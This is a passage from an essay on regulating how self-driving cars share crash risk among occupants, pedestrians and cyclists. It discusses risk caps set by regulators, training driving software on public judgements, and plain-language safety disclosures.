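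Berkey argues that it is wrong for any company to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one has done so, its competitors are probably permitted to follow. If that is right, one company can end voluntary restraint among all its competitors, which is a good reason for a legal limit.

A government could also ask the public. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample, or of voters, so that the division of risk rests on broad agreement. But in their sample, 93% had a driving licence, 78% drove regularly and nobody was under 18. A majority like that could vote to put more risk on people who only walk or cycle, so each group would need some minimum protection that a vote couldn't remove.

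The most defensible arrangement is for regulators to cap the risk to each group and for companies to decide how to stay within the caps. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and a designer could add the risk measures, but this would give the designer too much freedom. In the pedestrian example, the choice of measure decided whether the car braked hard or did nothing, even with the ranking fixed. The regulator would therefore also have to set the measure, the tail share and the threshold.

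People outside the car can't accept or contest a risk they haven't been told about, which is a strong argument for disclosure. Publishing exact rules, though, might let some road users exploit them, for example by cutting in front of a car known to give way. The Streetsblog article proposes a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how robotaxis behave around cyclists, pedestrians and others, and argues that regulators don't need every line of software. Such a contract would be more useful if it also stated the tail measure, any weights or caps, and the resulting risk to each group.

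The risks each group actually faces matter most, because a weight reflects only what the designer intended. One company's fleet might need years to produce reliable figures on deaths and serious injuries for each group, so in the meantime regulators would have to combine data from several companies or rely on simulations.
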